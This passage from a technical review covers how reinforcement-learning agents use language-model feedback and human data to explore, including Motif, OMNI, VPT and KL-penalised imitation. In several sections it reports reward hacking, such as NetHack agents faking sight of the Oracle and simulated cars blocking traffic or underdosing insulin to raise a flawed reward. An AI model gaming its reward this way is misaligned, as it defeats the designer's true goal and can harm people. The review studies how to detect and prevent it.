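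The task reward was already faulty, however, because agents received it for seeing anything that looked like the Oracle. The fault did no harm while agents were too weak to exploit it. Motif's reward taught them to survive and fight, and the task reward then rewarded them for using those skills to perform the trick. Rewriting Motif's reward in potential-based form would not have removed the fault. An agent that explores better is more likely to find any fault in its task reward, so a task reward that seems safe with weak agents may fail with stronger ones.

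The researchers also tried a second prompt with nearly the same meaning, which called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions" and asked Llama 2 to comment on its uncertainty. Agents trained with this prompt behaved differently and went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. The two prompts gave similar results on the ordinary score task, so testing there would not have revealed the difference. When the researchers changed the success check to exclude hallucinating agents, Motif still solved the Oracle task, but less often.

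### Collecting judgements during training

Motif needs a varied set of recordings before training can begin, and collecting one may require an agent that already explores well. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) introduced ONI, a system that does not need recordings collected in advance. The agent keeps playing and learning while a language model on a separate computer judges messages, newest first. In a run of two billion steps, which took about 20 hours, a small version of Llama 3.1 judged about 810,000 messages, or about one for every 2,500 steps.

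Zheng and colleagues tried three ways of turning the judgements into a reward:

- Retrieval stores each message with a label, "helpful" or "unhelpful". A helpful message pays 1, and a message without a label pays nothing.
- Classification trains a network to predict the label, so it can also reward new messages that resemble helpful ones.
- Ranking compares pairs of messages with the Bradley-Terry formula, as Motif does.

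Only ranking can give a rare treasure a higher reward than a few coins, but it did not perform significantly better than classification, possibly because the agents saw only the early part of the game. Classification matched Motif on every task except finding the Oracle, where it still did well. Retrieval was nearly as good as classification, but its performance fell sharply when the researchers kept only 1 per cent of the labels, while classification still performed well. The Oracle results are hard to interpret because Zheng and colleagues kept a version of the task that they knew agents could hack.

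A faster version of ELLM did almost as well as Motif and ONI on the main tasks. It compared messages with goals by averaging the vectors for their individual words, which ignores word order. This failed on two opposite goals, to collect gold but not kill monsters, and to kill monsters but not collect gold. Stated this way, the goals contain the same words, so the resulting agents behaved almost identically. ONI's agents followed the goal they were given. Representing whole sentences, as the original ELLM does, might have distinguished the goals, but it made training about 20 times slower.

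A 2025 successor to Motif, called MaestroMotif, uses a language model's feedback to design separate skills.

### Choosing what to practise next

The same kind of judgement can decide which task an agent should practise. One established method favours tasks on which the agent is making learning progress, which also helps explain what people choose to practise. But, as in Du's example of rearranging furniture, an agent could make progress forever on trivial variations. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, added a language model to filter these out. (This is Jenny Zhang, not the first author of *BeBold*.)

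For each task, OMNI keeps two running averages of the agent's success rate, one of which responds more slowly to change. Learning progress is the absolute difference between them, after an adjustment that gives more weight to tasks with low success rates. Using the absolute difference means that the agent also returns to tasks it is forgetting. The language model reads which tasks the agent already does well and labels the others interesting or boring. The probability of practising task i is then

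P(i) = wᵢmᵢ / Σ wⱼmⱼ,

where wᵢ is higher for tasks with more learning progress, and mᵢ is 1 for an interesting task and 0.001 for a boring one.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in a version of Crafter without hunger or enemies. They used 15 tasks from the original game, which they defined as interesting, and added 90 boring ones such as "collect 7 wood". If all 105 tasks had the same learning progress, the boring ones would take up 86 per cent of practice without the language model and 0.6 per cent with correct labels from it. Another 1,023 tasks were impossible, and learning progress alone was enough to avoid them.

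The researchers also used BabyAI, with 1,364 possible tasks, and a simulated kitchen with no limit on the number of tasks. The table shows how many tasks the agents learned. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20 per cent of the time in the first two environments, or at least 60 per cent in the kitchen.

| How the agent chose tasks | Crafter, all tasks | Crafter, interesting tasks | BabyAI | Kitchen |
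|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Learning progress and interest (OMNI) | 82 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

OMNI's agents hardly practised the boring Crafter tasks but still learned at least 67 of them, which is more tasks than agents guided by learning progress alone learned in total. An agent that can collect one piece of wood and reach the harder achievements presumably needs little extra practice to collect seven.

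In Crafter and BabyAI, the language model's labels worked almost as well as labels from a perfect judge that the researchers built. However, the researchers decided what counted as boring and did not ask other people to rate the tasks. In Crafter, boring tasks were those that repeated a task, combined two tasks or renamed one. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can recognise redundant tasks, which is only part of judging what people find interesting.

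OMNI's advantage in the kitchen may have come from easier tasks as much as from more interesting ones. GPT-4 proposed new tasks that suited the agent's abilities, while the other two methods drew random tasks that were mostly too hard.

### Writing new tasks as programs

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) used language models to write the tasks themselves as computer programs. Each program creates a simulated world for a small robot, along with a reward and a test for success. One model reads descriptions of similar earlier tasks and proposes a new one, another writes the program, and a third compares the new task with earlier ones and discards it if it is uninteresting. The robot then trains on the remaining tasks. If it fails at one, the system can make the task easier or change the reward.

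In one run, the robots learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge rejected one. After learning to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, a robot learned to cross a bridge with both. After a robot failed to push a box on a moving platform, later platform tasks did not involve pushing.

To test the judge, Faldor and colleagues removed it, along with the request for interesting tasks in the first model's prompt. The tasks became significantly less varied, measured by the range of meanings their descriptions and programs covered. These runs assumed that the robot could learn every task. With real training, the full system also created and solved more new tasks that counted as interesting, but this measure is partly circular because a language model decided which ones counted.

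Fifty participants judged whether the robot had completed its tasks, and their verdicts agreed with the program's 72.7 per cent of the time. This figure does not measure whether the tasks were interesting. At that level of agreement, the system's record of what its robots can do may contain many errors, which could affect its choice of later tasks.

### Choosing where to return

*Go-Explore* (2019) keeps an archive of places the agent has reached. It repeatedly picks one, returns there without exploring on the way, and then explores from it with random actions. This stops the agent from losing track of promising places, but someone has to write rules for which places to keep and which to revisit. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the rules used the agent's location and number of keys.

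*Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) replaced these rules with a language model. GPT-4 picks the most promising place in the archive, chooses the actions to try from there, and decides whether each new place is interesting enough to keep. To see which of these decisions mattered, Lu and colleagues replaced them one at a time in three tasks: a puzzle where four numbers must be combined to make 24, a BabyAI task where one object must be put next to another, and a text game about cooking.

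| Version | Number puzzle | BabyAI | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 makes all three decisions | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Random choice of place to return to | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| Archive keeps every place | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| Random actions | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| All three replaced | 61% | 4% | 0% |

Choosing good actions mattered most in every environment. Choosing where to return clearly helped in BabyAI, but the evidence is weaker for the cooking game, where each success rate comes from 25 attempts and the margins of error overlap. Judging what to keep also made the archive easier to use, since the BabyAI archive grew about eight times as large without this step.

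The agent had only 250 steps for each BabyAI task, whereas an earlier language model agent had trained for 1.5 million steps. But the agent could return to any saved place instantly by resetting the simulator. A robot in a real house would have to find its way back, which takes time and may be impossible after it has broken something.

### Judging safety, and exploring where judges disagree

A judge can also warn an agent away from danger. In Choi, Cundy and colleagues (2022), in *LMPriors*, GPT-3 reads a description of a situation and an action, along with some examples, and labels the action good or bad. The new reward is

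task reward + P(good) − P(bad),

where the probabilities are those that GPT-3 gives to the two words. If it gives "bad" a probability of 0.8 and "good" 0.1 for driving towards a cliff, the agent loses 0.7. Choi and colleagues report good results when they used this to keep agents out of hazardous areas.

Choi and colleagues' example of a good event is an agent collecting a key in a puzzle. Rewarding this could lead to the same repeated pick-ups as in the locked building. They suggest potential-based shaping as a remedy, but a safety penalty applied this way would leave the shortest route to the goal optimal even when it crosses a dangerous area.

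All these methods treat the judge's answer as a guide to what is worth doing. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, instead reward an agent for going where the answer is uncertain. Their method, RUNE, is for agents that learn from people's choices between pairs of short clips of behaviour. It trains three reward models on the same choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, each from a different random start. The agent then receives

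mean of the three rewards + β × their standard deviation.

The three models tend to disagree more about behaviour that the choices don't cover well, and exploring that behaviour produces clips that are more useful to ask about. Each model's reward lies between −1 and 1, and β starts at 0.05 and shrinks during training, so the bonus is never more than about 0.06 per step.

Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on simulated robot tasks. With 500 comparisons, RUNE raised the success rate for closing a door from 80 to 100 per cent, and for closing a window from 86 to 99 per cent. Each figure is an average of five runs, and for some the runs varied greatly. RUNE also learned faster than methods that added a bonus for novelty or for errors in predicting what would happen next. A program made the choices without error by using the true reward. People make mistakes and disagree with one another, so three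 models trained on their choices might disagree in ways that more exploration would not resolve.

### Judging compared with suggesting

Judging what is interesting can take less information than suggesting goals. Unlike ELLM's language model, Motif's needs only a message about what has just happened, and doesn't need to know which actions the agent can take. But it judges events out of context, so it rates a message about opening a door as equally promising whether the agent is healthy or about to starve. OMNI needs more information than Motif, including a record of what the agent can already do and a reliable way to tell whether it has completed a task.

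Judging also slows long training runs less than suggesting does. At ELLM's 0.02 seconds per request, asking for suggestions at each of two billion steps would take more than 15 months unless the answers could be reused. Motif's 500,000 comparisons can be used to train any number of agents, and ONI adds its judgements without making the agent wait. Intelligent Go-Explore consults the language model far more often per step, which is practical only because it needs so few steps.

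A language model that suggests goals can leave out a necessary one. A model that judges events can reward the missing step as soon as it happens, but the agent first has to reach that step by chance or with the help of other rewards. If the judge rates a common event too highly, the mistake may also affect all of training, because the reward model applies it to every similar message.

### Do the judgements match people's?

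None of these experiments directly compared a language model's judgements of what is interesting with people's. Two studies from 2025 did, but neither involved tasks for an agent.

*A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared people's and language models' ratings of how interesting mathematics problems are. Their average ratings agreed fairly closely, with the models' averages accounting for between 48 and 78 per cent of the variation in people's averages, depending on the model (correlations of about 0.69 to 0.88). However, only one model, a small one from Mistral, came close to reproducing how widely people's opinions of the same problem differed.

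*Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025) compared people's judgments of whether photographs were interesting with those of language models, including GPT-4o. The judgments generally agreed, but mainly because both people and models rated almost every image interesting. If a person and a model each picked 95 per cent of images at random as interesting, they would agree on about 90 per cent of images by chance. A judge that rates everything interesting gives an agent no guidance, which is a reason to ask for comparisons, as Motif does.

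A language model that matches people's average judgment of what is interesting may be enough to keep an agent away from solid stone and endless wood collecting. It is less useful when people's interests differ, because a single model's average steers every agent toward the same things.

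## Human behaviour as a starting point and a constraint

Language models draw on what people have written. Recordings of people acting also contain knowledge that few would write down, such as how long to hold the mouse button to fell a tree in Minecraft. The simplest way to use such recordings is behavioural cloning, in which a neural network learns to predict what a person did from what the person had seen. Training minimises

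−Σ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ),

where oₜ is what the person saw at time t, aₜ is what they did, and π is the policy. The sum is small when the policy gives high probabilities to the actions people took.

A designer can use the cloned policy as a starting point and improve it by reinforcement learning. The designer can also use it as a reference policy and penalise the agent for departing from it. Many systems do both.

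### Learning Minecraft from online videos

People have posted a vast amount of Minecraft play online, but the videos don't show which keys the players pressed. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, a project at OpenAI, filled in the missing actions in four steps:

1. Paid players recorded their play along with their key presses and mouse movements.
2. A neural network learned from 1,962 hours of these recordings to work out the action at each moment from the images before and after it. It got 90.6 per cent of key presses right.
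3. The researchers collected about 270,000 hours of online video, kept 70,000 hours of suitable play, and used the network to label the actions.
4. A second network learned to predict those actions from past images alone.

The first network's task is easier because its input includes the images that follow each action. If a menu opens in the next image, for instance, the player must have just pressed the key that opens it. Later tests suggested that 100 hours of labelled play would have been almost enough.

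The agent used an ordinary mouse and keyboard and acted 20 times a second. Collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, so an agent that attacked at random half the time would succeed with probability (1/2)⁶⁰, or about one in 10¹⁸. The cloned policy learned to collect logs and turn them into planks, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players.

Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of play, which usually takes skilled players more than twenty. They rewarded the agent for obtaining the items needed along the way.

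| Starting policy | KL penalty | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Random | No | Almost nothing; it never collected logs reliably |
| Cloned from all the videos | Yes | Everything up to mining iron ore and making furnaces, but not smelting iron |
| Cloned, then trained further on videos of the early game | Yes | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
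| The same | No | Only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

People with the same goal and time limit made an iron pickaxe in 57 per cent of episodes, found diamonds in 15 per cent and made a diamond pickaxe in 12 per cent. Each result for the agents comes from a single training run, but the differences between them are large.

The MineRL competitions, which began in 2019, used the task of finding a diamond in Minecraft to test how well agents can use human priors. They gave entrants recordings of human play and limited how much their agents could practise. According to Baker and colleagues, earlier agents found diamonds in about 0.1 per cent of 15-minute attempts, even with simplified controls.

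The last row of the table shows that a human starting policy was not enough. The cloned policy had seen people smelt iron but could not show that skill until it had the materials. While the agent was learning to chop trees, training could overwrite such unused skills before they had earned any reward. To prevent this, the researchers added the penalty

ρ × KL(cloned policy ‖ agent's policy),

where ρ sets its size. This took the place of a common bonus for keeping actions random. With that bonus, an agent that sees no difference in value between its actions picks among them evenly. With the KL penalty, it does what a person would probably do, which is much more likely to lead somewhere.

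A large ρ kept the agent from learning the task, and a small one failed to protect its skills. Baker and colleagues therefore started ρ at 0.2 and reduced it by 0.05 per cent after each of about 4,000 rounds of training, which brought it down to about 0.03.

### How strongly to hold an agent to human behaviour

A short calculation shows what such a penalty does. Suppose the agent makes a single choice. People take action a with probability h(a), and its reward is r(a). The agent picks its own probabilities π(a) to maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from human behaviour:

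Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) log(π(a) / h(a)).

To find the best policy, define

π\*(a) = h(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ h(a) exp(r(a)/β).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(a) = β log(π\*(a)/h(a)) + β log Z. Putting this into the first formula turns it into

β log Z − β Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π\*(a)).

The agent cannot change β log Z. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when they are the same. The best policy is therefore π\*, in which each action's probability is proportional to its human probability times exp(reward/β).

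Suppose people choose three actions with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and the rewards are 1, 1.5 and 3.

| Strength of the constraint | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human behaviour | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| β = 1 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| β = 0.5 | 34% | 39% | 27% |
| β = 0.25 | 2% | 7% | 91% |

If the third action exploits a mistake in the reward, a strong constraint keeps it rare, but it comes to dominate as the constraint weakens. It becomes as likely as the first action when β falls to about 0.47, where its extra reward of 2 equals β log 70. An action that people never take keeps a probability of zero however high its reward.

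Baker and colleagues measured the divergence in the opposite direction, Σ h(a) log(h(a)/π(a)). This penalises the agent mainly for neglecting common human actions, and hardly at all for taking rare ones. The best policy is then π(a) = βh(a)/(c − r(a)), where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 1, the third action has a probability of 46 per cent instead of 6. The agent may even choose an action that people never take, so this version protects human skills better than it prevents exploits.

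### Playing and driving with people

An agent can win at chess without playing like a person, but one that has to cooperate with people needs to follow their conventions. For example, driving on the left is as safe as driving on the right if everyone does the same, so agents that practise only with copies of themselves (self-play) may settle on either side, regardless of which one people use.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, looked for agents that play both well and like people. Imitation alone is not enough, since a chess program trained to copy players rated 1900 to 1999 is clearly weaker than they are, except in very fast games. Adding a search that favours human-like moves raised the share of these players' moves that the program predicted correctly from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent. In chess and Go, imitation models with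 search won more than 85 per cent of games against the same models without it.

Jacob and colleagues' method for games with simultaneous moves, piKL, maximises reward minus λ times the KL divergence from a policy trained to imitate humans. They tested it on a version of the seven-player board game Diplomacy in which players cannot communicate. With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human moves as well as the imitation policy did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a weaker penalty, λ = 0.001, it scored about 5 per cent higher than search without the penalty and predicted human moves about 6 per cent better. They also report that the direction of the KL divergence was not critical in their games.

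*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the same idea during training. Its agent, Diplodocus, models other players as following human habits to varying degrees, but gives those habits little weight in its own choices. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, each game had six people and one agent. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27 and 26 per cent of the points, and an agent that had learned by self-play without human data averaged 13 per cent. An equal share would be 14.3 per cent. The margins of error were about 4 percentage points, too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people.

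Games among AI agents separate the effect of a human starting policy from that of a lasting constraint. The agent trained by self-play from scratch scored 13 per cent. A similar agent that started from a cloned policy, but had no penalty for departing from it, scored 15 per cent, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29 per cent. Most of the benefit of starting from human play seems to disappear without the penalty. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), on the cooperative card game Hanabi, likewise keeps the same cloned policy as the reference throughout training so that the agent does not drift from human conventions.

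*Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) applied this to simulated traffic. Its agents received a reward of 1 for reaching their destination and a small penalty for departing from a policy cloned from 30 minutes of human driving. In the main test, one agent drove among cars that replayed recorded human journeys, in 10,000 traffic scenes it had not trained on.

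| Agent | Reached destination | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 44.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |
| Self-play | 67.4% | 27.3% | 7.0% |
| Self-play with human penalty | 76.3% | 14.7% | 9.3% |

When copies of the unconstrained self-play agent controlled every car, only 8.9 per cent collided. The agent could drive, but it had learned to rely on other cars behaving as it did.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) combined 30 minutes of human driving with about 63 years of simulated practice. A penalty based on the human data cut collisions that were the agent's fault from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent. The agents kept larger gaps and gave way at junctions, and their average journey took 64 time steps instead of 38. Their crashes were also milder, with the share that changed a car's speed by more than 15 miles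 per hour falling from 23.3 to 2.0 per cent. But they left the road more often, in 1.4 per cent of scenes compared with 0.6 per cent without the penalty.

A competing model that learned mainly by imitating 52 days of driving was more similar on average to recorded human driving, scoring 0.755 against 0.725, but it caused more collisions, at 1.6 per cent. All these tests used replayed or simulated drivers, and replayed cars cannot react to the agent, so it is unknown how the agents would interact with live drivers.

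### Constraining the situations an agent reaches

The penalties described so far compare what the agent and a person would do in the same situation. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan argue in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that this comparison can miss reward hacking, because small differences in action can lead to very different situations. Suppose a person steps left or right with equal probability, and an agent steps right 55 per cent of the time. The KL divergence is only 0.005 nats per step. After 10,000 steps, the agent will be about 1,000 steps to the right of the start, while the person will usually be within 200 steps of it.

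In one of their tests, an agent gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, but its reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The agent gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy each time, so its actions stay close to that policy's while the patients' blood glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues also define reward hacking. Designers usually choose a reward because it correlates with their true goal in ordinary circumstances. In traffic, for example, a higher average speed normally means shorter journeys. The definition therefore requires the reward to correlate with the true goal in the situations the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on that reward does worse on the true goal than the reference policy. Cars trained to raise average speed blocked a slip road, so motorway traffic flowed freely while the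 cars behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers rarely do this, so the correlation found in normal traffic no longer held.

They propose a penalty based on the occupancy measure, which is the discounted share of time an agent spends in each combination of situation s and action a:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the expected sum of γᵗ over the times t when the agent is in s and takes a.

To compare the agent with the reference policy, they use the chi-squared divergence,

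χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ_ref(s, a) − 1.

The χ² divergence rises faster than the KL divergence when the agent favours actions the reference policy rarely took. In the three-action example, lowering β from 1 to 0.25 raises the KL divergence from 0.08 to 3.9 nats and the χ² divergence from 0.3 to 82.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved that if the reward and the true goal have a correlation of k under the reference policy, then

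true gain ≥ (1/k) × (measured gain − √((1 − k²) χ²)).

Both gains are improvements over the reference policy, in standard deviations. The agent must also avoid anything the reference policy never does. If k is 0.8 and the agent's measured reward has risen by 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.5, when χ² is 1. When χ² is 4, the lower bound drops to −0.25, so the agent may be worse than the reference policy.

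Occupancy is harder to penalise than actions because it can't be calculated directly. The researchers estimated it with a second neural network trained to distinguish the agent's experience from the reference policy's. The table gives the median score on the true goal over five runs. Higher is better, and the scales differ between tasks.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions (KL) | Penalty on occupancy (χ²) |
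|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, the agent hacked the reward in every task. Penalising actions prevented the worst reward hacking but did not really improve on the reference policy in the insulin or pandemic tasks. In the traffic task, where the reference policy was a standard model of human driving, the two penalties worked almost equally well.

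These results use the best penalty size for each method, which the researchers found by measuring the true goal. A designer who could measure the true goal would not need the faulty reward. However, the occupancy penalty worked over a wider range of sizes, so a designer who couldn't measure the true goal would be less likely to choose a size that fails.

### Copied mistakes and missed discoveries

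A reference policy contains mistakes as well as skills, and some of the mistakes come from the recording process. Cornelisse and Vinitsky had to estimate drivers' steering and acceleration from the recorded positions of their cars. When they replayed these estimates, more than 12 per cent of cars left the road. Their trained agents left the road only 2 to 4 per cent of the time in the training scenes, so the reward had corrected most of the errors. The rate rose as they strengthened the penalty for departing from the reference policy, which shows that the agents were still copying some of the errors.

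Cloning can also exaggerate a habit. Minecraft players are idle about 35 per cent of the time, such as when they wait or fetch a drink. Baker and colleagues' early cloned policies were often idle more than 95 per cent of the time, until the researchers removed many of the idle moments from the data. Other mistakes cancel out. Jacob and colleagues note that chess programs trained on weak players can beat those players, because each person makes different mistakes and the program learns what they have in common, which would include any mistake that most of them make.

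The KL formula also shows why a constraint limits discovery. If people take an action once in a million times, it needs an extra reward of β log 1,000,000, or about 13.8β, to become as likely as something they nearly always do. The same requirement applies to a brilliant new strategy and to a way of cheating, since both are rare and earn high reward. No choice of β will allow one and prevent the other, so the designer needs another way to tell them apart.

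Fading the penalty, as Baker and colleagues did, avoids the limit on discovery. Their agent made iron pickaxes and found diamonds more often than people with the same time limit. But as the penalty fades, the reward increasingly determines what the agent learns, even if that is an exploit. A fading penalty is suitable when the reward is sound and exploration is the problem, but a lasting one makes more sense when the designer doubts the reward.

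### Language models in place of recordings

When there are no recordings of people doing a task, a language model can supply the likely actions. PriorZero, the planner by Xiong and colleagues, uses these suggestions only at the first step of each search, because it predicts later steps as lists of numbers, which the language model cannot read. The language model also has to describe the situation without favouring any action before it rates them, so that it does not choose an action first and then justify it.

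Training alternates between the planner and the language model, with 2,000 updates for the first and then 200 for the second. The language model learns from how much better an action turned out than the planner had expected:

advantage = rewards over the next n steps + predicted value after n steps − predicted value now,

with later terms discounted. A small KL penalty keeps the language model close to its original version.

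Xiong and colleagues compared PriorZero with simpler uses of a language model on one text game. Agents got stuck at low scores when the language model chose every action, when it was trained by reinforcement learning alone, or when it was used to predict what would happen next. These comparisons come from single runs.

### What people judge to be human-like

An agent can be close to human data by a numerical measure and still look strange to a person. In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge how human-like an agent's movement looked. Each judge watched six pairs of short videos from a 3D video game. In each pair, one video showed a human player going to a target and the other showed an agent doing the same. The judge chose the one that moved more like a human would in the real world, gave a reason, and said how certain they were.

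The researchers tested three agents that reached the target about equally fast. Two came from earlier work and had learned only to reach it quickly. The third was also penalised for swinging the camera, hitting walls and moving slowly, and it could turn by finer angles. These penalties, like those Flageat and colleagues used for a robot arm, were meant to change which behaviour was best.

| Agent | Judges | Median share of correct choices |
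|---|---|---|
| First earlier agent | 50 | 83% |
| Second earlier agent | 50 | 83% |
| Agent with style penalties | 92 | 50% |

Half of the judges of the third agent scored between 33 and 67 per cent, as would be expected from guessing on six pairs. This agent had never learned from recordings of people. A designer who knows which behaviours reveal an agent as artificial can therefore make it look human without imitation, at least for a task as simple as walking to a target.

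To find out what judges looked for, two researchers sorted 395 of the written reasons into categories. The most common reasons concerned smooth movement, a sensible response to the surroundings and an apparent goal. The researchers' agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.84 on a first sample and 0.78 on a later one, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This agreement shows that the categories were clear, but it doesn't measure whether the judges agreed about which videos looked human.

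The judges did not all interpret the question the same way. In a sample of 53 reasons they gave, 11 were clearly about how people play video games, only 2 were clearly about how people move in real life, and the other 40 were unclear. Someone playing a game may brush against a wall after glancing away, which would look odd in a person walking down a street.

More and less accurate judges mentioned smoothness about equally often, but the more accurate ones tended to see smooth movement as human, while the less accurate ones more often saw it as machine-like. Experience with video games made no measurable difference to accuracy.

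## When the agent itself is a pretrained language model

A designer can also use a pretrained language model as the agent. The model reads a description of its situation and writes its next action, so its policy contains human knowledge before any training on the task. In the locked building, it would probably look for a key straight away.

The same knowledge can lead the agent to act too soon. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls this premature exploitation, in which the agent follows what it learned in training before it has found out how the new environment differs. The main difficulty is then getting the agent to gather information first.

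### Early tests on slot machines and Little Alchemy 2

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models explore in-context?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on problems like the slot-machine tasks used with people. In one problem, the model chose among five buttons 100 times. One button gave a reward 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent. The models received no extra training, only a prompt with the rules and the results so far.

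GPT-4 was the only model that explored well, and it did so with only one prompt, which included a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a summary of how often it had tried each button and the button's average reward. Step-by-step reasoning was not enough when the prompt gave a plain list of past results instead. In many of the other combinations of model and prompt, the model stopped choosing the best button early on and never returned to it, while in some it kept choosing almost evenly among all five.

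A player who tries each button once and then always picks the one with the highest average will abandon the best button for good in at least 35 per cent of games. The best button fails on its first try 40 per cent of the time, and at least one of the others succeeds on its first try with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87 per cent. When both happen, the player never returns to the best button, because its average stays at zero while the average of any button that has succeeded stays above zero.

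With five buttons, a program can easily work out the averages. The need for a summary is a more serious limitation in a richer environment, where the agent has to decide for itself what is worth recording.

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compares language models with human players of Little Alchemy 2. People found 42 elements on average, GPT-4o found 35, and o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, found 177. The models without such reasoning chose elements mainly by uncertainty, whereas people also favoured empowering elements, which can lead to many new combinations.

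Pan and colleagues explain the difference by the order in which a model computes things. A language model processes its input through a series of layers. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler components, to find the layers where each quantity appeared. Uncertainty and the model's choice appeared in early layers and empowerment in later ones, so the model may choose a combination before it has worked out what the result would be useful for. Reasoning in writing would give o1 a chance to use what the later layers compute. However, o1 differs from the other models in many ways, and some of its success may come from memory, since lists of the game's recipes are easy to find online.

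### Training agents to explore

Developers often train language model agents with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt receives an advantage,

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely. If every attempt in a group fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. For a task that the model solves once in 2,048 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has only a 0.8 per cent chance of including a success.

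In Strategy-Guided Exploration, the agent writes a strategy before it acts. To make the attempts in a group differ more, the method raises the temperature, which controls how random the model's words are, for the strategy but not for the actions. A temperature of T raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so two words with probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent at a temperature of 1 have 75 and 25 per cent at a temperature of 2. A different strategy is more likely to lead somewhere new than random variation in actions, which often changes nothing important, as when an agent taps a different part of the same button on a phone screen. After a failure, the agent sometimes criticises its strategy and writes another.

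*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* reports that the original model solved 69 per cent of a set of programming problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. The agent succeeded on 64 per cent of single attempts after training with the best rival method, and on 73 per cent after training with Strategy-Guided Exploration. It must therefore have learned to solve some problems that the original model never solved, amounting to at least 4 per cent of the set. A novelty reward based on random network distillation did worse than ordinary GRPO.

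Ye and colleagues instead reward exploration directly. For each environment, they list checkpoints that a good explorer should discover, such as places, important objects and what the agent can do with them. The reward is exploration checkpoint coverage,

ECC = checkpoints discovered / checkpoints on the list.

Suppose four attempts discover 20, 40, 40 and 60 per cent of the checkpoints. Their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, so the agent learns something even if it cannot yet complete any task in that environment. Each checkpoint counts only once, so the agent cannot get more reward by watching a noisy television.

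Training alternates between exploring for this reward and doing tasks for the usual one. In a new environment, the agent first explores for a fixed number of steps without a task, writes a summary of what it found, and then reads that summary while it works on tasks. Ye and colleagues tested this in simulated homes, science experiments and a crafting game. Agents trained only on tasks tended to stop exploring early or keep returning to the same few situations. Those also trained to explore covered more of each environment and did better at the tasks afterwards. Someone still has to choose the checkpoints, much as Hafner chose Crafter's achievements, but only for the training environments.

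Another method changes what the agent learns before reinforcement learning begins. Developers usually train an agent to imitate recorded commands, and the recordings also contain the computer's replies, which the agent reads but does not learn to predict. In ActObs, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, train it on both, minimising the average of

−log p(command | history) and −log p(reply | history, command)

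over all the words in the recordings. To predict the replies, the agent has to learn what its commands do.

Researchers trained two sizes of the Qwen3 language model on 50,000 recordings of another model using a computer terminal. They compared two ways of using the recordings, then applied the same GRPO training to each model. The tests were 89 terminal tasks and 225 code-editing tasks. Before GRPO, the two methods gave similar results on the terminal tasks. The table shows the share of tasks solved after GRPO.

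| Model and test | Commands only | Commands and replies |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, terminal, one attempt | 5.6% | 7.2% |
| Smaller model, terminal, 16 attempts | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Larger model, terminal, one attempt | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| Larger model, terminal, 16 attempts | 23.6% | 27.0% |
| Smaller model, code editing, one attempt | 9.7% | 13.9% |
| Larger model, code editing, one attempt | 12.7% | 14.2% |

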